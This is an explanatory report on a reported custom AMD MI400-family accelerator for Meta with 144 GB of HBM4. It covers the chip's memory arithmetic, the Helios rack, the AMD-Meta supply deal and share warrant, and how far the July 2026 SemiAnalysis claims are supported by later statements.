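# Meta's reported custom AMD MI400 accelerator with 144 GB of memory

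## Background: the chip, its memory and the work it would do

On 22 July 2026, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) that Meta had chosen a cut-down custom version of AMD's newest AI chip. This version reportedly has half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, and the stacks are shorter. The same day, Tom's Hardware reported in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, crediting SemiAnalysis, that the chip would have 144 GB of memory, a third of the 432 GB on AMD's full chip.

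SemiAnalysis says Meta wants the smaller chip for its recommendation systems, the software that ranks posts and ads. It thinks this is a bad trade-off because the same chip would be poor at running large language models. Much of the disagreement is about how much memory a chip carries, how fast the chip can read it, and which of the two a given job needs.

### Inside the package

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of the work of running an AI model. Most accelerators descend from graphics chips, and people in the industry still call them GPUs. The "chip" Meta buys is a package of separate pieces of silicon, called dies, that the manufacturer joins to each other and to stacks of memory so that they work as one device.

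AMD's white paper on the MI455X, its full-size model for large AI systems, lists eight compute dies, two fabric and cache dies, two input/output dies and twelve stacks of memory. The compute dies do the arithmetic, and the chipmaker TSMC makes them on its most advanced process, which is 2-nanometre. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, four compute dies sit on top of each fabric and cache die. These lower dies route data around the package, hold 192 MB of very fast working memory, and contain the controllers that read and write the memory stacks. The input/output dies handle all traffic leaving the package for the host processor, other accelerators or the wider network.

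AMD builds the chip from many small dies so that a manufacturing defect ruins less silicon and the scarce 2-nanometre capacity can go to the circuits that benefit most from it. This makes assembly riskier, because a bad bond can spoil good dies.

The MI455X package also divides naturally into two matching halves, each with one fabric and cache die that serves four compute dies and six memory stacks. Software can already treat the halves as two separate pools of memory. Apart from the height of the stacks, one half has the components that Ma and colleagues attribute to the custom Meta part. This comparison is only an inference from the layout of the standard part. It makes the reported proportions plausible as engineering, but it is not evidence that AMD builds the custom part as half an MI455X.

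### Capacity and bandwidth

The memory in these packages is HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory. A manufacturer stacks thin memory dies vertically, and the package maker places each stack right beside the processor, close enough for thousands of parallel connections. Two quantities describe the result. Capacity is how much data the memory holds at one time, in gigabytes. Bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and processor each second, here in terabytes per second. People often speak of "more memory" as if the two rose together, but they come from different sums:

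- capacity = number of stacks × layers per stack × gigabytes per layer
- bandwidth = number of stacks × connections per stack × speed of each connection

Each memory layer in the MI455X holds 3 GB. A stack of twelve layers, called 12-Hi, holds 36 GB, and the chip's twelve stacks hold 432 GB. An 8-Hi stack has eight layers and holds 24 GB. Tom's Hardware arrives at the 144 GB reported for Meta's chip by adding up six 8-Hi stacks.

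For the second sum, *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) gives 2,048 data connections per stack, each running at about 7.6 gigabits per second. Twelve stacks have 24,576 connections. Multiplying by the speed and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 23.3 TB/s. The number of layers does not affect this figure, so a shorter stack holds less data but delivers it just as quickly at the same connection speed.

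Nvidia's rival accelerator, Rubin, has eight 12-Hi stacks to AMD's twelve, which gives it 288 GB, a third less than AMD's. But Nvidia runs each connection at around 10.7 gigabits per second, as ServeTheHome points out, and reaches a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, only slightly below AMD's. Capacity alone doesn't determine bandwidth, so the 144 GB figure isn't enough to establish how fast the custom Meta part can read its memory.

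### Buying by the rack

AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026, the day after the SemiAnalysis article. It has 432 GB of memory, 50% more than the 288 GB in its predecessor, the MI355X. The larger change is in how the accelerators connect. AMD's earlier systems closely linked eight accelerators, but the MI455X is its first for a rack in which 72 work together, which AMD calls Helios.

The 72 accelerators form a scale-up domain, a group with links so fast that each accelerator can read and write the others' memory directly, and a program can treat the group almost as one machine. Beyond the rack, accelerators have to send each other messages over a slower scale-out network. AMD gives each MI455X 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth and 0.6 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth, a sixth as much. A model too big for eight accelerators used to need the slower network, but in Helios it can spread across 72 accelerators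 and 31 TB of HBM4 first.

A Helios rack holds eighteen compute trays, each with four accelerators and one AMD EPYC server processor (CPU). Six switch trays, with two switches each, sit between the compute trays. Every accelerator connects directly to all twelve switches, so any two accelerators are one hop apart. Each CPU has 1 TB of ordinary memory in the reference design, and StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* gives a maximum of 4 TB with the largest memory modules now on sale. The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide and draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, and AMD says liquid cooling removes roughly 89% of the heat.

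The accelerators are hard to buy separately because they are of little use without the switches, the copper cabling behind the trays, and a building that can supply the power and coolant. AMD now describes the rack, rather than the chip or server, as the basic unit of AI computing. But Helios is a blueprint that AMD leaves to partners to build, and a large customer can alter it. Meta is well placed to do so because the Helios rack's double-width cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that AMD (2025) credits to Meta.

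The choice of accelerator therefore also affects how much computing power a buyer gets for the money spent on the rest of the rack. Smaller accelerators provide less computing power, but the switches, cables and CPUs around them cost the same. Buyers try to account for this with total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price plus the cost of power, space and operation over the hardware's working life. Ma and colleagues say that Meta bases its hardware decisions largely on TCO, comparing what Nvidia, AMD and its own chip designers can offer across a range of workloads. The workloads matter as much as the prices, because a rack with a lower price can still cost more per unit of useful work.

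### Recommendation and language models

When someone opens Facebook, ranking models estimate how that person will respond to each candidate post or ad, and the best-scoring ones go into the feed. These models depend on embedding tables, which are very large lookup tables that hold a list of numbers for each user, ad or item. To score one ad for one person, the system fetches a few entries scattered across the tables and runs them through a neural network. This produces many small reads at unpredictable addresses. Ma and colleagues explain Meta's preference by saying that the work needs a lot of CPU processing and that the tables can sit in the CPU's own memory, because bandwidth matters less for small scattered reads than for language models. On that view, Meta wants more CPU for each unit of accelerator. A Helios tray has one CPU for four accelerators, so halving the accelerators doubles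 the CPU's share without adding CPUs.

Meta has built its own chips for ranking and recommendation for some time. Its MTIA 200 accelerator, from 2024, ran only ranking and recommendation models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* reports that a successor optimized for the same work, the MTIA 300, is already in production. The work is also demanding. Meta's engineers opened a talk at the 2026 Hot Chips conference with their recommendation model and the challenges of training it, according to ServeTheHome (2026). It would therefore not be odd for Meta to want an AMD accelerator for recommendation alone, although it would compete with Meta's own chips.

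A large language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the accelerators read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. In "mixture of experts" models they read only a fraction of them. AMD estimates that the largest models need trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of memory requests per token, and memory bandwidth often limits their speed. Capacity matters because the model has to fit in memory. A trillion parameters at four bits each occupy 500 GB, more than one MI455X holds, and every conversation in progress adds a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. When a model does not fit on one accelerator, engineers divide it among several, which then have to exchange data. Peddie (2026) writes in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that memory capacity governs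 how many GPUs each model needs. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Training a model also depends on memory and fast links, and requires a large amount of additional computation.

### Four similar names

Product names changed during the reporting on this accelerator. The safest is MI400, the name of the family, which AMD (2026) launched with two members, the MI455X for large AI models and the MI430X for scientific computing.

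The name "MI450" is used more loosely. In October 2025 AMD used "MI450 Series" for the 432 GB accelerator that it later sold as the MI455X. It quoted a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s, which had risen to 23.3 TB/s by the launch. In February 2026 The Next Platform (2026) still listed the MI450, the MI430X and the MI455X as three separate products. Official descriptions of Meta's chip still use the older name. The opening summary of Futurum Group's *Will Meta's Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* describes the companies' agreement of 24 February 2026 as concerning a custom GPU "based on the MI450 architecture", and AMD wrote in July of "a custom MI450-based GPU". AMD's technical name for the architecture is CDNA 5. "MI450-based" therefore identifies the generation of Meta's chip but not its size.

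The name MI450X has referred to two different products. SemiAnalysis adopted it early, in *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), and Ma and colleagues at the firm still used it in July 2026 for the full twelve-stack part. Three days later, the firm's *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) used MI455X instead. On 12 November, AMD gave the name MI450X to a new product with the core computing power of the MI455X but only eight memory stacks and 288 GB. Peddie reports that the two have the same memory bandwidth, 23.3 TB/s. To reach that with a third fewer stacks, each connection must run at about 11.4 gigabits per second, 50% faster than in the MI455X.

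| Name | Meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| MI400 | The whole family | AMD, July 2026; headline of Tom's Hardware |
| MI450 | The generation or architecture; before launch, also the 432 GB part | AMD, October 2025; AMD, July 2026; Futurum Group |
| MI455X | The full part, 432 GB | AMD; Cozma and colleagues; Shan and colleagues; Tom's Hardware, which also writes "custom Instinct MI455X" for Meta's version |
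| MI450X, first use | The same full part | Patel and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
| MI450X, since 12 November 2026 | A different part, 288 GB | Peddie |

The name MI450X has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both lead to 144 GB. SemiAnalysis described Meta's chip as a halved MI450X. The chip listed under that name today has 288 GB, and half of that is 144 GB, in four twelve-layer (12-Hi) stacks. In the July article, Ma and colleagues start from a different chip with twelve stacks, halve the number to six, and cut each stack from twelve layers to eight. The capacity is the same, but six stacks have 50% more connections than four and would deliver 50% more bandwidth at the same speed.

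## What the July 2026 report says

Ma and colleagues give the custom chip only a few paragraphs. Most of their article attacks Meta's infrastructure organisation, which designs and buys the company's servers and networks. They describe middle managers defending pet projects, and a review that cuts the bottom 10% to 15% of staff every six months and so rewards quick, visible work. Their examples include a chip start-up that Meta bought for more than $2.5 billion and two server designs they consider expensive mistakes. They present the AMD chip as the latest mistake of this kind. Because they use the chip to support this criticism, they argue against it at length and cover the reasons for it in a few sentences.

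The custom chip's existence was already public before the report. AMD (2026) had announced in February that Meta's first deployment would use a custom GPU based on the MI450 architecture, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed this on a later earnings call, which Ma and colleagues cite. The claims about the chip's size, purpose and history are SemiAnalysis's own. Several of them concern TBD Lab, the group inside Meta Superintelligence Labs that builds Meta's most capable models.

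| Claim by Ma and colleagues | How they put it | Support they give |
|---|---|---|
| AMD is making Meta a custom MI450-based GPU | Fact | Su's remarks on an earnings call |
| It has half the compute silicon and half the memory stacks | Fact | None stated |
| Its stacks are 8-Hi, where the full part has 12-Hi | Fact | None stated |
| Its input/output is the same as the full part's | Assumption | Meta's rack has the same number of switches |
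| Meta wants it for recommendation, to get more CPU per GPU | Fact | A comparison with Ariel, an earlier Meta server |
| Recommendation teams chose it before TBD Lab existed or had a say | Fact | None stated |
| TBD Lab has no interest in it | Fact | Too little compute and memory per rack next to Nvidia's Rubin |
| TBD Lab will prefer Rubin, and AMD will lose sales | Forecast | The same comparison |
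| The choice is a disaster, and AMD should press Meta to take the full part | Opinion | Their view that the full part can compete with Rubin |

### The hardware

The free section of the article gives fractions and stack heights but not the 144 GB figure, which follows from them if each memory layer still holds 3 GB, as in the standard version. Ma and colleagues also don't give the number of compute dies. Three days later, Shan and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, reported that the custom version has four compute dies instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of twelve. The numbers for the standard version match AMD's own, but the halved numbers come only from SemiAnalysis.

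The report's statement about input/output (I/O) is a guess: "we assume that the amount of I/O is the same." If Meta halved the computing power of each accelerator and kept all its links, each unit of computing power would have twice the bandwidth to the rest of the rack. That would help when many accelerators work on one model, and would offset some of the damage that Ma and colleagues expect.

Shan and colleagues then published figures that fit badly with this assumption. They report that the standard Helios rack has twelve switches of 102.4 terabits per second each, for a total of about 1,229. They report that Meta's version has six switches of 51.2 terabits per second each, for a total of about 307, a quarter as much. If Meta's rack also holds 72 accelerators, its switches can carry about 4.3 terabits per second for each accelerator, while a standard MI455X can send 14.4.

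The two articles may be compatible. The standard rack's twelve switches sit in six trays, so a count of trays could give six for both racks. Shan and colleagues also do not specify which network Meta's six switches serve, although they mention them right after describing the scale-up switches. The custom part's input/output is still unknown, and any calculation that assumes full-size links should note this.

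### Who chose the chip

According to Ma and colleagues, the infrastructure teams responsible for recommendation made the decision "before TBD Lab was formed or could have its say." If TBD Lab did not yet exist, the recommendation teams chose a chip for the work Meta had at the time, and the company's priorities then changed. If TBD Lab existed but nobody consulted it, the failure is the kind of mismanagement the article is about. Ma and colleagues give no date for the decision. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), traces the rebuilding of Meta's AI organisation to the poor reception of its Llama 4 model a little over a year before. A decision older than TBD Lab would therefore probably date from 2025 at the latest, well before the February 2026 agreement with AMD. Ma and colleagues do not explain why nobody revisited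 the decision before that agreement.

The July 2026 report says TBD Lab currently "has no interest in this system" because a rack of the smaller chips would have much less computing power and memory than a rack of Rubins. That is a sensible reason for a group training large models to refuse the chip, but it is the authors' explanation, and they quote nobody from TBD Lab. The reported refusal applies only to the cut-down chip. The authors think the lab "would actually consider" the full version if Meta switched to it.

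They add that outside customers would not want the chip. This matters for Meta's finances because, as they note, the company plans to sell computing capacity to other firms. If Meta no longer needed a recommendation chip, it would be harder to rent out than a standard one.

Ma and colleagues report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, issued an "edict" that new systems must work for the entire business, serving generative AI as well as ranking and recommendation. They treat the AMD chip as a plain breach of it, but that depends on when he issued it, which they do not say. If the recommendation teams had already chosen the chip, they did not defy him, though Meta would still have had a reason to revisit its order for the chip. It is also unclear how well a system must handle both kinds of work to comply. The custom part could presumably run a language model, only less efficiently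 than the full version.

Ma and colleagues expect the decision to "nuke AMD's volume at Meta" because TBD Lab would buy Rubin instead. In what they call a "public outcry," they urge AMD to deal with the lab directly and supply it with the normal chip. They are inconsistent about how final the choice is, writing that the decision "was made" but making their forecast conditional on Meta choosing the half-size design. Shan and colleagues also call for a change of plan, but they report that most of Meta's orders for this generation are for the cut-down version, which would make a change more expensive.

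### What Tom's Hardware added

Anton Shilov's story for Tom's Hardware, published the same day, takes its specifications from SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm them. Shilov mostly adds his own reasoning about their consequences, and he is more favourable to the chip.

He argues that a chip with a third of the memory should be much cheaper to make because HBM4 is extremely expensive, and that a smaller package would lower the cost further. He concludes that Meta could save "tens of millions of dollars", but he gives no chip prices or quantities, so the figure is little more than a guess. He also expects the custom part to use significantly less power on recommendation work with little loss of performance. Lower power is likely because the chip has half the silicon, but the performance claim depends on how much of the full chip Meta's ranking models would have used, and he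 gives no measurement of that. Overall, he thinks the design could have a substantially lower total cost of ownership if Meta runs the chips mainly on recommendation for their whole working lives.

Ma and colleagues write that Meta's goal was more CPU for each unit of GPU, whereas Shilov writes that Meta customized the chip both to reduce costs and to suit recommendation. These aims are compatible, but buyers would need to test for them differently. A buyer who wants to save money should compare the price of the whole rack per unit of ranking work, while a buyer short of CPU has other options, such as adding CPU servers.

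Shilov also credits SemiAnalysis with saying that the chip offers better bandwidth per dollar for recommendation. The free part of the article doesn't make that claim, and the article plays down the importance of bandwidth for this kind of work. The claim is still reasonable, because shorter stacks reduce the cost of memory without necessarily reducing bandwidth.

His main objection is the loss of interchangeability. Meta could move a standard MI455X from ranking ads to training a language model whenever its needs changed, but the custom part could leave it with a very large stock of accelerators suited to the wrong work. This argument does not depend on inside information about Meta and applies to any specialized chip whose buyer cannot predict demand several years ahead.

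Shilov infers from this that Nvidia may gain, because Meta's frontier AI division would need general-purpose accelerators and Meta already runs a lot of Nvidia hardware. He introduces this expectation with "If the report is accurate." Ma and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, but their agreement adds little support because both start from the same unconfirmed specifications.

### Where the information comes from

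Elsewhere in the article, Ma and colleagues attribute some claims to unnamed former Meta chip employees. The passage on the AMD chip cites no source except in an illustration credit to AMD and SemiAnalysis, so it is unclear whether the specifications came from someone at Meta or AMD, a supplier, or SemiAnalysis's own modelling. The article includes no comment from Meta or AMD.

The free text ends shortly after the AMD passage, and the rest, which is for paying subscribers, covers Meta's networks and remedies for its culture. Ma and colleagues write that they had reported the custom GPU "for many months" in their Accelerator Model, a subscription service that tracks the designs and volumes of AI chips, so more of the evidence may be there. Selling this data gives the firm a commercial reason to publish striking claims that advertise it, but also a reason to get specifications right, since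 subscribers pay for that detail.

The firm's relations with AMD are unusually close. Shan and colleagues write that Su has taken calls from them and adopted many of their suggestions, and that they meet AMD's software executives every couple of months. This gives the firm access to AMD and a stake in AMD following its advice. Hostility to AMD or Meta is a poor explanation for the story. Shan and colleagues now give AMD a "great chance of success" against Nvidia if it solves two problems, and Kan and colleagues, writing two weeks before the July article, thought Meta had the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, though they mentioned that one manager hired from OpenAI's computing team had already left because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation. The firm would have more reason to exaggerate the harm done by the smaller chip than to invent the chip's dimensions.

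Neither AMD nor Meta appears to have responded publicly to the July article, and no outlet seems to have independently confirmed the specifications. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because a supplier has good reason not to discuss a customer's private design. AMD says the partnership's systems are for large-scale training and inference and does not single out recommendation. That does not contradict SemiAnalysis, because ranking models also need training and inference.

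The closest thing to a reaction comes from SemiAnalysis itself. Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 July that Zuckerberg had begun "rapidly exploring changes" to infrastructure strategy and culture after their colleagues' article. They do not report that Meta had changed its chip order.

### The firm's record on AMD

In an earlier forecast about AMD, from 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the company's first large rack to link 128 accelerators. Wccftech repeated the forecast, with a launch by the second half of 2026 and a smaller version linking 64. The timing was about right, but the rack, Helios, links 72. AMD may have changed the unfinished product after Patel and colleagues wrote about the two sizes in April 2025, so their information may have been accurate when they published it.

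Early in 2026 the firm forecast a delay to the MI455X rack. It expected only engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year, with mass production and the first "production tokens" (output from models in real use) slipping to the second quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* quotes AMD vice president Anush Elangovan's reply: "your assessment is still wrong." Killian's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* points out that both sides could be right, because AMD was promising shipments in 2026, and "shipments" can mean anything from a few early samples to full deployment.

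Events since then favour AMD. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported the company's statement in July that Helios would ship within months. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported that by 3 November Su was telling analysts that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. She said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had racks online and were running their latest models on them. If so, SemiAnalysis was wrong about the first production tokens by about half a year, though it may have been closer on mass production. Su gave no number of racks and expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, and in July Shan and colleagues still described a slow ramp, with reliability problems in the cabling behind the trays.

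The firm did better at predicting AMD's customers. On 22 July, the day of the Meta article, AMD and Anthropic announced a deal for 2 gigawatts of MI450-generation accelerators, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027 (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). Shan and colleagues write that their paid model had listed Anthropic as a future AMD customer three months earlier. Only subscribers can check that, though Shan and colleagues also mention a social media post from the week before the announcement.

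The claims about Meta's chip resemble the customer tip more than the delay forecast. They describe an existing design and existing orders, which someone at either company or its suppliers could know about, and the firm repeated them in more detail three days later. The halved silicon and shorter stacks are therefore credible, though unconfirmed. The prediction that AMD will lose Meta's business is less credible because it depends on decisions Meta had not yet made.

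AMD's later announcements do not establish the accelerator's specifications. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, quotes Su on 28 October: "With Helios now running at Meta." AMD had promised in February to supply the custom GPU for Meta's first gigawatt, so those racks may already contain it. However, neither Su's remark nor her comments on 3 November identify the accelerator.

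## What AMD and Meta have said and done

AMD and Meta have published the main terms of the purchase, a contract that entitles Meta to AMD shares, and several statements about the arrival of Helios racks at Meta. They have described the financial terms much more clearly than the hardware.

### The agreement of 24 February 2026

AMD and Meta announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct accelerators over several product generations (AMD, 2026). They gave only this electrical capacity, not a number of chips. They expected shipments for the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of 2026. That deployment would use the custom MI450-based GPU, AMD's new "Venice" server CPUs and the Helios rack. The companies promised the custom GPU only for this first gigawatt. Meta could use standard or later accelerators for the other five, so a poor choice now need not affect the whole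 programme.

According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Meta committed to buying only the first gigawatt of the deal. The commitment covers "certain AMD Instinct GPU products", which AMD does not identify, so it is unclear whether Meta could take the standard part instead of the custom one without renegotiating.

Meta has to buy a gigawatt of AMD hardware even if TBD Lab refuses the smaller chip. The sales at risk are mainly the other five gigawatts, which Meta has not committed to buying. This limits the damage that Ma and colleagues predicted in July, when they wrote that the chip would destroy AMD's sales at Meta.

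MarketBeat reports that AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told analysts to expect "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" in revenue from the Meta deal. Fortune (2026) put the deal at up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. The price of an accelerator can't be calculated from either figure, because Hu did not break the revenue down and AMD is also supplying CPUs and other parts of the rack.

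Meta did not mention a custom GPU in its own post about the agreement. The omission is not a denial, since Meta was a party to the joint announcement. In the post, Meta describes a "portfolio-based approach" in which different suppliers support different workloads alongside its own chips. A specialized accelerator fits that approach well, but Meta did not assign AMD a particular workload.

### How the warrant works

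As part of the deal, AMD gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, so Meta would pay at most $1.6 million for all of them. Meta has to earn the shares in stages, called tranches, and each tranche has several conditions:

- **Purchases.** The first tranche requires AMD to ship the first gigawatt. Meta earns the full 160 million shares only if it buys all six.
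- **AMD's share price.** The price has to reach set thresholds, which rise to $600 for the last tranche.
- **Further conditions.** Once a tranche has vested, Meta must still meet technical and commercial conditions before it can take the shares.

Under AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), any shares that Meta has not earned by 23 February 2031 lapse. Unearned shares also lapse if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause.

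AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and the exercise conditions in the public copy of the warrant. The missing schedule also describes which products the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether buying standard MI455X accelerators would earn Meta as many shares as buying the custom part. If the standard accelerators would earn fewer, Meta would have a financial reason to keep the custom part even if its engineers preferred the MI455X. The two companies could remove that incentive, because they can amend the warrant by written agreement.

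Meta does not need to pay even the one cent in cash. It can give up a few of the shares instead, under this formula:

shares received = Y × (A − B) / A

Here Y is the number of shares Meta claims, A is the market price and B is the one-cent purchase price. At a market price of $484, roughly AMD's close on 3 November, Meta would give up about 3,300 of the 160 million shares.

The shares would be worth about $77 billion at $484 each and $96 billion at $600. The $96 billion figure is close to Fortune's estimate for all the hardware in the deal. Meta would earn an average of about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth $12.9 billion at $484. AMD has not published the size of the tranches, so the number for each gigawatt may differ.

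The companies agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as "a sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the products, which also fairly describes its economic effect. AMD's other shareholders would bear much of the cost, because the new shares would dilute their stakes. Any estimate of Meta's savings from the custom part should include this discount, which could be far larger than the saving from using less memory.

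The warrant also gives Meta a strong reason to keep buying from AMD, which counts against the prediction that Meta will turn to Nvidia. It rewards Meta for the quantity it buys, even if other hardware would suit the work better. But Meta cannot count on the full reward, which depends on AMD's share price.

### Spring and summer 2026

In a statement published with AMD's first-quarter results, Su said leading customers' forecasts for the MI450 series and Helios had exceeded the company's initial expectations, but she did not name the customers (AMD, 2026). Ma and colleagues do not attribute any of the custom chip's dimensions to her earnings-call remarks.

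At AMD's Advancing AI event in July, Su spoke with Santosh Janardhan, the head of the Meta infrastructure organisation that SemiAnalysis criticized the same week. In its account of the conversation, AMD (2026) wrote that Meta had early access to Helios and that engineers from both companies were testing it. AMD also wrote that Meta "plans to deploy" the custom GPU.

According to the account, Meta began with AMD's MI300X and then used the MI350 series for training, including for recommendation and ranking models. AMD hardware's existing role in that work makes it more plausible that Meta wants the custom part for recommendation. But it also means Meta could do some of the work without a cut-down chip, so the question is whether the smaller version does it more cheaply.

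Ma and colleagues reported in SemiAnalysis that Meta wanted more CPU for each unit of GPU because recommendation needs it. AMD also treats this ratio as important, but for a different reason. It wrote that "the balance between CPU and GPU performance becomes even more consequential" as AI agents spread. Agents carry out tasks in several steps, and CPUs run their code, operate their tools and manage their data while accelerators run the model. A rack with a larger share of CPU could therefore suit agents as well as recommendation, so a high CPU share may not show that a machine was built for recommendation. AMD did not say that agents were why Meta wanted a custom GPU.

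The two companies' stated aims support arguments both for and against a specialized chip. AMD wrote that flexibility matters as much as scale, which favours an accelerator that Meta can move between jobs. It also praised matching "the right hardware to each workload", which favours specialization. Meta can pursue both across its fleet, but may have to choose between them when designing a single chip.

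In its 23 July launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD was more specific about other customers than about Meta. It said that Anthropic would deploy the MI455X and that OpenAI was optimizing its models for the same part. OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter. AMD described its work with Meta as "co-designing" for gigawatt-scale deployments.

### Helios at Meta in October and November

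On 27 October, AMD announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems. Dina reports that Meta was still testing the systems and that AMD expected wider deployment "in the near future". EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) notes that AMD did not say when the wider deployment would happen or how many systems were involved.

AMD also announced that it would invest $1 billion in Meta's share offering. In a filing the day before, Meta had said that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had a nonbinding interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of its shares. According to EconoTimes, that filing did not give an amount for AMD or confirm a purchase. The investment is much smaller than the potential value of the warrant, which gives Meta the right to buy AMD shares, and is less than 1% of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.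 The purchase would strengthen the companies' financial ties, but it is not evidence of which accelerator Meta is getting.

Nvidia's pledge was three times as large and accompanied a wider hardware partnership. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* that Meta plans to use more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and that Nvidia will help improve the performance of Muse, Meta's family of language models. The plan fits SemiAnalysis's prediction that TBD Lab would choose Rubin, but it does not show that AMD lost orders as a result, since Meta was expanding its use of both suppliers.

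A week later, on 3 November, AMD reported its third-quarter results, and Su told analysts that Meta and other customers were running their latest models on Helios racks. This is limited evidence against SemiAnalysis's delay forecast, because the forecast concerned the first output from models in real use and the October announcement suggests that Meta was only testing.

In *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), 东方财富网's slightly shortened Chinese translation of the call, Su says that production of the MI450 series and Helios was still at an early stage. Kovar reports that customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD hardware in 2027. Anthropic's first gigawatt would leave about 2 for Meta, OpenAI and AMD's other customers. Meta may well receive much of its first gigawatt in 2027, although AMD has not published a completion date.

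The same results included a $1.1 billion charge, or 66 cents per share, for the warrants that AMD had given to Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's warrant, from October 2025, also covers up to 160 million shares and 6 gigawatts. The charge was the first effect of either agreement on AMD's reported earnings, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD reported earnings of $1.46 per share, or an adjusted $2.09 excluding the charge and other items.

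The charge was non-cash, and neither customer had earned any shares by 26 September, the end of the quarter. That is unsurprising for Meta, whose first tranche requires a full gigawatt of shipments. International Business Times links the timing of the charge to the first MI450 shipments. But "MI450" can mean the whole generation, and the reported total combines the two customers, so the charge cannot show whether AMD had shipped the custom part to Meta.

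### "Efficient inference compute" and recommendation

In February, Zuckerberg said that the partnership would "deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence." Inference compute could be for ranking ads as easily as for answering questions, but "personal superintelligence" points more clearly to personal assistants, which Meta builds on language models.

A commentator quoted by Tom's Hardware expected AMD's chips to handle live AI traffic such as image editing and sticker generation. That would be a third use, besides recommendation and the largest language models. A chip with less memory might suit it if the models were small enough. The commentator was only guessing about Meta's plans, but "inference" does cover jobs with very different hardware needs.

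In October, Zuckerberg linked AMD more closely to language models, calling it "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models." That compute includes CPUs, however, and Dina reports that AMD's CPUs support Muse, the personal agent that shares its name with Meta's models. Zuckerberg's remark does not establish that AMD accelerators do most of this work, and it cannot describe a custom GPU that Meta had not yet deployed.

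The best official evidence for the reported purpose is AMD's October statement that Meta already uses Instinct accelerators in production for training and for ranking and recommendation. The statement concerns existing hardware, but it shows that recommendation is an ordinary use of AMD accelerators at Meta. Zuckerberg's wording is weak evidence against SemiAnalysis's account, because a chief executive announcing a deal worth tens of billions of dollars has more reason to promote superintelligence than ad ranking. He was also describing the whole partnership, and the custom chip belongs only to its first stage. Recommendation is a plausible main purpose for the chip, but neither company has confirmed it.

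### Which accelerator is in Meta's racks

The official descriptions of the custom GPU changed little between February and November, while the Helios racks went from a plan to working hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Custom GPU | Helios at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | AMD, with Meta | Promised for the first gigawatt | Shipments to begin in the second half of the year |
| July | AMD | Meta "plans to deploy" it | Meta has early access and is testing |
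| 27 October | AMD, as reported by Dina | Meta will deploy it | First systems installed and in testing |
| 3 November | Su, as quoted by Kovar | No mention in the quoted remarks | First racks online |

Meta's first racks probably contain the standard accelerator. In October, AMD announced that Helios was running at Meta and, in the same release, described the custom GPU as something Meta would deploy later. EconoTimes also describes the custom GPU as planned. In November, Su mentioned volume shipments of the MI455X and the customers' first racks in one sentence, which also suggests that the first racks use the standard part. Starting with standard accelerators would let Meta test the cooling, cabling and software before its own chips arrived.

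The evidence is not conclusive. "Will deploy" could refer to a large rollout, in which case the test racks might already hold early custom chips. AMD might also count Meta's version as an MI455X in a general statement to investors. The February agreement does not settle the question, because the few test racks might not be part of the first gigawatt.

There is no public confirmation that AMD has shipped the custom part. In the Chinese translation of the November call, Su discusses the MI455X, the MI430X and the future MI500 but does not mention a custom GPU for Meta. The translators shortened the call, so the omission means little by itself. Neither company appears to have announced a shipment by 5 December, but AMD's schedule allows shipments to start as late as 31 December 2026.

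It is also unknown whether Meta changed the design after SemiAnalysis urged it to take the full chip. Three months later, in their October announcement, the companies still planned a custom GPU rather than the standard part. But they had never published its specifications, so Meta could have added memory or computing silicon without the official wording changing. A late change would be difficult. AMD wrote in July that decisions about memory, power, cooling and networking "can't wait until final qualification", the last round of testing before deployment.

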